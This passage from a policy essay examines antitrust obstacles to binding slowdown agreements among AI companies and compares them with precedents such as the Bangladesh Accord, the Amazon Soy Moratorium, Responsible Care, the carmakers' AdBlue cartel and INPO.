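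However, a contract that limits only its signatories is an odd way to keep out competitors, since start-ups and foreign developers remain free to catch up. The objection applies better to boycotts of outsiders, or to costly standards that the leaders later persuade Congress to impose on everyone. It also applies if the signatories charge more or offer less while they wait. In Gan's main example, the best common rule raises the share of computing power that serves customers from 45 to almost 95 percent. Subscribers would get something in return for slower improvement if they received that extra capacity, but the agreement would look much more like a cartel if the companies left it idle and kept prices high.

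An exemption could cover only limits on dangerous development and leave prices, capacity and customers to competition, since regulators could check prices more easily than companies' motives.

### Routes to permission

Several routes exist or are under discussion:

| Route | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department | Yes | No |
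| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Not as it stands | No, but it can limit damages |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly, if the president approves | It could provide a defence |
| Exemption in the Schiff–Banks bill | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose |
| Law that requires companies to slow down | Yes | Largely |

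A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review. The department may answer that it does not currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favorable answer states only the department's present intention, and it does not bind customers or state attorneys general. Felstead thinks AI companies may not have asked partly because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

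In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November exchange among antitrust experts, most contributors opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, including prompt review letters. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that the engineers' case may forbid agencies to weigh safety against competition at all. If so, guidance would help companies share findings but could not make a binding pause enforceable, because a judge would not have to follow the guidance. One contributor, who wanted neither to exempt the companies nor to trust them, preferred that regulators set rules in advance.

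The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures. It requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face single instead of treble damages. The Act could cover a contract to develop safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell and most agreements that restrict their other research, so it would not cover a pause or a limit on the pace of development. Felstead proposes a narrow amendment for pauses that respond to specific dangers, with a time limit and a transparent process that outsiders can review.

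The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. This route would require no new law, but it would need support from an administration that has dismissed the companies' request.

Congress has a closer model in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The agencies had said in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such exchanges, but companies remained uncertain until the Act passed 20 months later. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports the bill and was written by members of an institute that advised its sponsors. It reports that antitrust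 concerns have kept members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, from even discussing how to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies go well beyond conversations and agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI to reduce listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and self-improvement that creates such risks. They would first have to tell the Justice Department which danger they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need its approval.

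The bill has strong safeguards against abuse, but some of them would also weaken a contract. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any part of the agreement serving another purpose was insubstantial. A signatory accused of a breach could therefore argue that the contract was illegal because its partners had really wanted to save money. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by letting a Chinese developer take the lead. Since the exemption for agreements covers only delays and limits, a contract to share the prize would probably remain illegal.

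Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. But the companies would then no longer need a contract to set the limit. Private agreements are proposed because governments have failed to act, yet in the United States companies could safely sign a binding speed limit only after Congress or the president had acted.

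## What binding industry agreements have achieved elsewhere

In other industries, companies have signed agreements to limit harm that governments were failing to prevent. None of them gave up anything as valuable as what AI companies are competing for. But some of the agreements lasted for years, long enough to show how companies act when keeping a commitment becomes inconvenient.

### Clothing brands in Bangladesh

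In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The factories inside made clothes for Western brands. Bangladesh had few building inspectors, and the brands' home governments did not regulate factories there.

Before the disaster, unions had offered the brands a binding contract that, much like an assurance contract, would take effect once four large brands signed. Only two did, one of them PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein. Gap helped draft the text but announced in October 2012 that it would keep monitoring its own suppliers, according to Clean Clothes Campaign, a network that campaigns for garment workers. After the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed a successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 it had 220 brands,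 according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

Each brand promised for five years to:

- let independent engineers inspect its suppliers' factories and publish what they found
- require the factories to make repairs by set deadlines, and stop buying from any that refused
- negotiate prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable for the factories
- help pay for the inspections.

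Unions held half the seats on the committee that heard complaints. Either side could take the committee's decision to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories. In the first 1,100 or so, they found over 80,000 hazards, such as locked exits, bad wiring and overloaded floors. When the five years ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards from the first inspections, although most had missed their deadlines. These are the Accord's own figures, and nobody knows how many repairs the factories would have made without it.

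In 2016 the two union federations took two brands to arbitration in The Hague. According to the law firm Freshfields, the federations alleged that the brands had not made suppliers repair their factories on time and had not negotiated terms that the suppliers could afford. The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that the claims could go ahead. One brand settled that December. The Financial Express' *Global apparel brand agrees to fix B'desh factory flaws* reported that the other agreed the next month to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million going to repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a workers' support fund. The brands' names remained secret, according to *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* by IndustriALL, one of the two federations.

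The threat of arbitration did produce money, though at most about $13,000 for each factory in the second case. The process was also slow enough that an AI company could train and use several models in the time it took the unions to get a ruling that their case could begin. The Accord's deadlines were precise, but its duty to make repairs affordable was not, and because both brands settled, the tribunal never decided what "financially feasible" terms were.

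The Accord's most useful feature for AI may be its choice of parties. Unions enforced it, and they did not compete with the brands or gain from unsafe factories. If two AI companies had a contract only with each other and both came to prefer racing, they could agree to overlook each other's breaches or cancel the contract. This would be harder if the contract gave an independent body acting for the people at risk its own right to enforce the terms and veto any cancellation.

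Walmart, Gap and other companies, most of them North American, refused to sign the Accord. In July 2013 they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories and required repairs. No union was a party to it or could take a member to arbitration over unsafe factories. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety* credits the Accord's success to its binding terms and "real punishments". Yet when the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs.

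On those figures, the weaker agreement did no worse. The comparison is rough, because the Alliance covered fewer factories and kept its own count. Several hundred factories also supplied members of both groups, so some repairs that the Alliance counted may have been due to the Accord. Alliance members might also have done less if campaigners had not had a stricter agreement to compare them with. Still, the figures give little reason to think that arbitration made the difference. Under both agreements, engineers inspected the buildings and brands stopped buying from factories that refused to repair them.

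The Accord ended in Bangladesh partly because the government and the courts pressed it to leave. In 2020 it handed its inspections to a local council run by factory owners, brands and unions.

### Soy traders in the Amazon

The Amazon Soy Moratorium began in 2006, after Greenpeace campaigned against companies that bought soy from cleared rainforest. Soy traders agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land deforested after a cutoff date, eventually set at July 2008. This was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets farmers in the Amazon clear 20 percent of their land. According to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026), the traders that joined bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy.

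Satellites and government farm registries showed which farms had cleared forest. Traders had to block those farms, and independent auditors checked the traders' supplier lists every year, according to the investment website MarketBeat. A blocked farm lost access to most buyers. Traders risked only their reputations, since they could leave at any time. The moratorium therefore wasn't a binding agreement between traders, although it set a common rule for farmers.

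Before the moratorium, farmers made nearly a third of their new soy fields by clearing forest. Afterwards that share fell almost to zero, while the area planted with soy more than tripled. Rausch and colleagues say that the moratorium reduced deforestation in areas at risk from soy by 35 percent in its first ten years, saving 1.8 million hectares of forest.

That estimate comes from a 2020 paper by Heilmayr, Rausch and others, and has a margin of error of about 0.9 million hectares. Brazil's government also had a plan against deforestation, which cut clearing by an estimated 60 to 80 percent, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fire in the Brazilian Amazon*. To separate the moratorium's effect from the government's, Heilmayr and colleagues compared the Amazon with the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the moratorium did not cover. But the moratorium may have pushed some clearing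 into the Cerrado. If so, the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the extra clearing there makes the moratorium look more effective in the Amazon than it was.

Staff of WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which helped to run the moratorium, co-wrote the 2026 article, so they also have a stake in its estimates. Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) describes a paper, used in court by a farming lobby that opposes the moratorium, which denies that the moratorium reduced deforestation at all. Experts consulted by Repórter Brasil found flaws in the paper's methods. The near-disappearance of new soy fields on freshly cleared land is hard to explain without the moratorium, but its effect on total deforestation is much less certain.

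Like other precise rules, this one missed part of the harm. It applied only to land planted with soy, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from older fields. It also didn't cover forest that fire and logging had damaged but left standing. From 2001 to 2018, such damage released about as much carbon as deforestation did, or more.

### How the moratorium ended

Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law in 2024 that took tax incentives away from companies in agreements like this one. In *Moratória da Soja versus Incentivos Fiscais*, a report for the state's audit court, Bandeira (2025) set out to list the signatories and the incentives they had received. Bouças (2026) reports in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* that Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws.

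On 18 August 2025 the competition authority, CADE, opened a case against two trade associations and 30 exporters as a suspected cartel (CADE, 2025). It ordered them to stop their audits and to stop publishing lists and reports. On 30 September CADE's council upheld the order but delayed it until 1 January 2026. According to CADE, the commissioner in charge of the case argued that rivals can harm competition by exchanging information about suppliers and sales volumes, even if they never discuss prices. Rausch and colleagues later found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium's area, which is evidence against a price cartel but not against the harm the commissioner described.

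CADE's order left each trader free to refuse soy from cleared land but stopped the traders from monitoring one another. A similar order would be especially damaging to an agreement between AI companies, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model rivals can hold back only if they learn quickly enough what the others are doing.

A Supreme Court judge suspended the CADE case, but the tax change still drove companies out of the moratorium. Mato Grosso's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and within days the traders' association and many of its members said they were leaving. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* named the tax change as a key factor. Any company could have stayed by giving up its tax breaks, but by July the moratorium's website listed no signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest*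 (2026).

On 12 August the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered CADE to close its proceedings (Richter, 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). Three judges dissented in part because they thought CADE should decide whether the pact was valid. But the court let states withhold tax benefits from companies that take part in such agreements. The traders' association welcomed the ruling and spoke of the moratorium in the past tense (Sa Pessoa, *Contradictions found in Brazil's goal to slow soy production, Amazon deforestation*).

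A binding contract with a large penalty for leaving might have kept the traders in, but every year they would have had to choose between paying the penalty and losing their tax breaks. Traders that foresaw this might never have signed. Hostile states could undermine the agreement without banning it, by making membership cost each trader more than it was worth.

Most of the traders that left have kept their own promises to reduce deforestation. Rausch and colleagues expect these to work less well than the moratorium, because a farmer refused by one trader can sell to another with looser rules. They project 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. The soybean growers' association answered that deforestation alerts in the Amazon fell by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026, as the moratorium was collapsing. It is too early for this to settle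 the matter, since the traders did not leave until the middle of that period and the government was enforcing its own rules throughout. In *Reviver a Moratória da Soja*, De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026) call for Brazil to revive the agreement and close its loopholes.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry feared tighter regulation, and in 1989 its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to adopt codes of practice on matters including pollution, plant safety and transport. According to Nash, who compared such codes, trade associations impose them only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

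The codes were broad, and in the early years members judged their own progress. The association did not expel members for doing badly. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked anyway by comparing the pollution of members and non-members in a sample of about 1,500 companies, allowing for plant size and products. It found that members improved no faster than non-members, and Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that they improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

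Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems with self-regulation programmes. Companies with poor records are keen to join because they have the most to gain from a good label (adverse selection). Once they have joined, they can neglect the work because nobody checks (moral hazard). Companies that stay out benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

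Before the programme began, an accident at one chemical company pulled down the share prices of others. Afterwards, these losses were much smaller. King called this a financial success in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, though his research had found no improvement in the members' conduct. Investors may have had other reasons to be calmer, and pollution data do not show whether the companies became better at preventing accidents. Still, a weak agreement could reassure outsiders without reducing the danger, and an AI pledge that did this could delay a useful law.

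Responsible Care later required outside auditors to certify its members. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has concluded that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

### Carmakers that agreed to clean less

Diesel cars can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A car with a larger tank can use more solution between refills and clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but a larger tank costs more and takes up more space. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology and reached an understanding on tank sizes, how far a car should go between refills and how much solution it would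 use.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. It found that they and Daimler could have cleaned exhausts better than the law required but had assured each other that none would compete by doing so. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

The carmakers had no contract, penalties or inspectors, and did not need them, because each was willing to save the cost of a larger tank as long as its rivals did the same. Any of them could check on a rival by buying one of its cars and measuring the tank. The Commission did not have to calculate how much extra pollution resulted, because European law forbids agreements aimed at restricting competition, whatever their effect.

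Competition would have pushed the companies to do more, but cooperation let them do less, which is the reverse of a safety race. The same could happen among AI companies wherever they compete to be safer. If each signatory learns that its rivals plan to spend exactly the contractual minimum on safety, it no longer has to worry that one of them will win customers or researchers by spending more. A contract could reduce this risk by leaving each company free to exceed the minimum and forbidding them to discuss how much they plan to exceed it by. The Commission did accept the carmakers' joint work on common standards for the solution's quality and for the filler neck, through which drivers refill the tank.

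The Commission learned of the cartel because it waives the fine for the first company that confesses. An AI contract could do the same for the first signatory to report that it and others have been ignoring a term. Each company involved would then have to worry that another would report the breach first.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

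About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a week or two, including engineers on loan from other operators. The team watches the staff at work, interviews them and grades the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it tells the chief executives of all the member companies how the plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades in setting premiums, so a bad grade raises a plant's premiums.

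INPO could not shut a plant, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could. At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's peer pressure succeeded only after the NRC had used that power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left.

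In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. INPO and the NRC still didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel.

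INPO is the closest of these cases to an agreement between AI companies, since its members restrain themselves rather than their suppliers. But they had two reasons to cooperate that AI companies lack. Most were local monopolies when INPO began, so a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one, and an engineer on loan had few commercial secrets to steal. An accident at one plant could also hurt every operator. Another meltdown might have turned the public against all reactors, and under the Price-Anderson Act every operator must contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. Nuclear operators therefore largely escaped both causes of the race in Gan's model, because they had hardly any prize to compete for and the law made them pay for part of the hazard they created for others.

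### The cases compared

| | Enforceable penalties | Outside inspection | Precise terms | Few outsiders | Supportive state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bangladesh Accord** | Yes, through arbitration | Yes | Yes for deadlines, no for affordability | No, since many American brands stayed out | At first |
| **Soy moratorium** | None for traders, but farmers lost buyers | Yes, by satellite and audit | Yes | Yes | At first |
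| **Responsible Care, early years** | No | No | No | Partly, since most large producers joined | Neither helped nor opposed it |
| **Carmakers** | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| **INPO** | Indirectly, through insurance and the NRC | Yes, by other operators and the NRC | Partly, since inspectors use judgment | Yes, none | Yes |

The carmakers' agreement should be considered separately because they wanted to limit their effort. Of the other four programmes, the three with better results all had outside inspection, which Responsible Care lacked. Penalties distinguish them less clearly, since the soy traders faced none, and the Alliance, whose members no union could take to arbitration, reported as many repairs as the Accord. This fits King's view that programmes need outside pressure and impartial checks.

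Four cases that differ in many ways at once cannot prove much. Responsible Care lacked penalties and precise terms as well as inspectors, and the lack of any of these could explain its failure. The agreements that people still write about are also unlikely to be typical.

The two agreements that relied on state tolerance eventually lost it. Brazilian states broke up the soy moratorium after nearly 20 years, and the Accord had to give up its inspections in Bangladesh after seven. Support from governments elsewhere might not have saved them, because Mato Grosso controlled the tax breaks and Bangladesh controlled the factories. AI companies are similarly exposed to the American government, which buys their products, controls their exports and can withdraw their models from sale.

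### A bigger prize and a breach that is harder to see

Restraint cost little in the cases that worked. Brands that paid for repairs in Bangladesh lost little business to brands that did not. Soy farmers had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land cleared before the cutoff date, so they could expand for years without touching the forest. Even at the end, they could have increased their planted area by nearly 20 percent on their own farms without clearing anything. Still, the farmers fought the moratorium for years, and the traders left it when their tax breaks were at stake.

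An AI company would give up far more. On Gan's figures, a one-month head start might be worth $21 billion, about 9,000 times the Bangladesh settlement of $2.3 million. The closest equivalent to already cleared land is AI companies' existing models, which they could improve for customers and sell more widely during a slowdown. That would reduce the loss of income but would not replace the gain from being first.

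The brands and the soy traders were also large buyers who placed most of the burden on their suppliers. A farmer who cleared forest could not outvote the traders and had few other places to sell. AI companies that signed an agreement would have to slow themselves down, and each would be as powerful as the companies judging it.

Breaches were also easier to detect than they would be in AI. A satellite can photograph a cleared field, and an engineer can find a cracked column years after the builder made the mistake. Large data centres are visible from space, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. A better training method may leave no trace outside the company. Inspectors would have to work inside AI companies, as METR's now do at Anthropic, and would depend on the companies' records and staff.

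The soy traders refused indefinitely to buy crops grown on land cleared after July 2008, so a farmer gained little from clearing land even if satellites took a year to detect it. AI companies could try to copy this with a rule that no signatory may ever use or sell a model trained in breach of the agreement. Regulators have imposed similar orders, as when the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures in 2021.

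Such a rule would take away the model but not everything the company had learned from making it. A farmer who loses a field cannot carry its harvest over to the next one, but researchers who have seen a method work can use it again in a model that complies. The company could also have used the forbidden model to write code or design experiments before anyone found out. The rule would therefore do less to deter companies from training a model to speed up their own research than from training one to sell.
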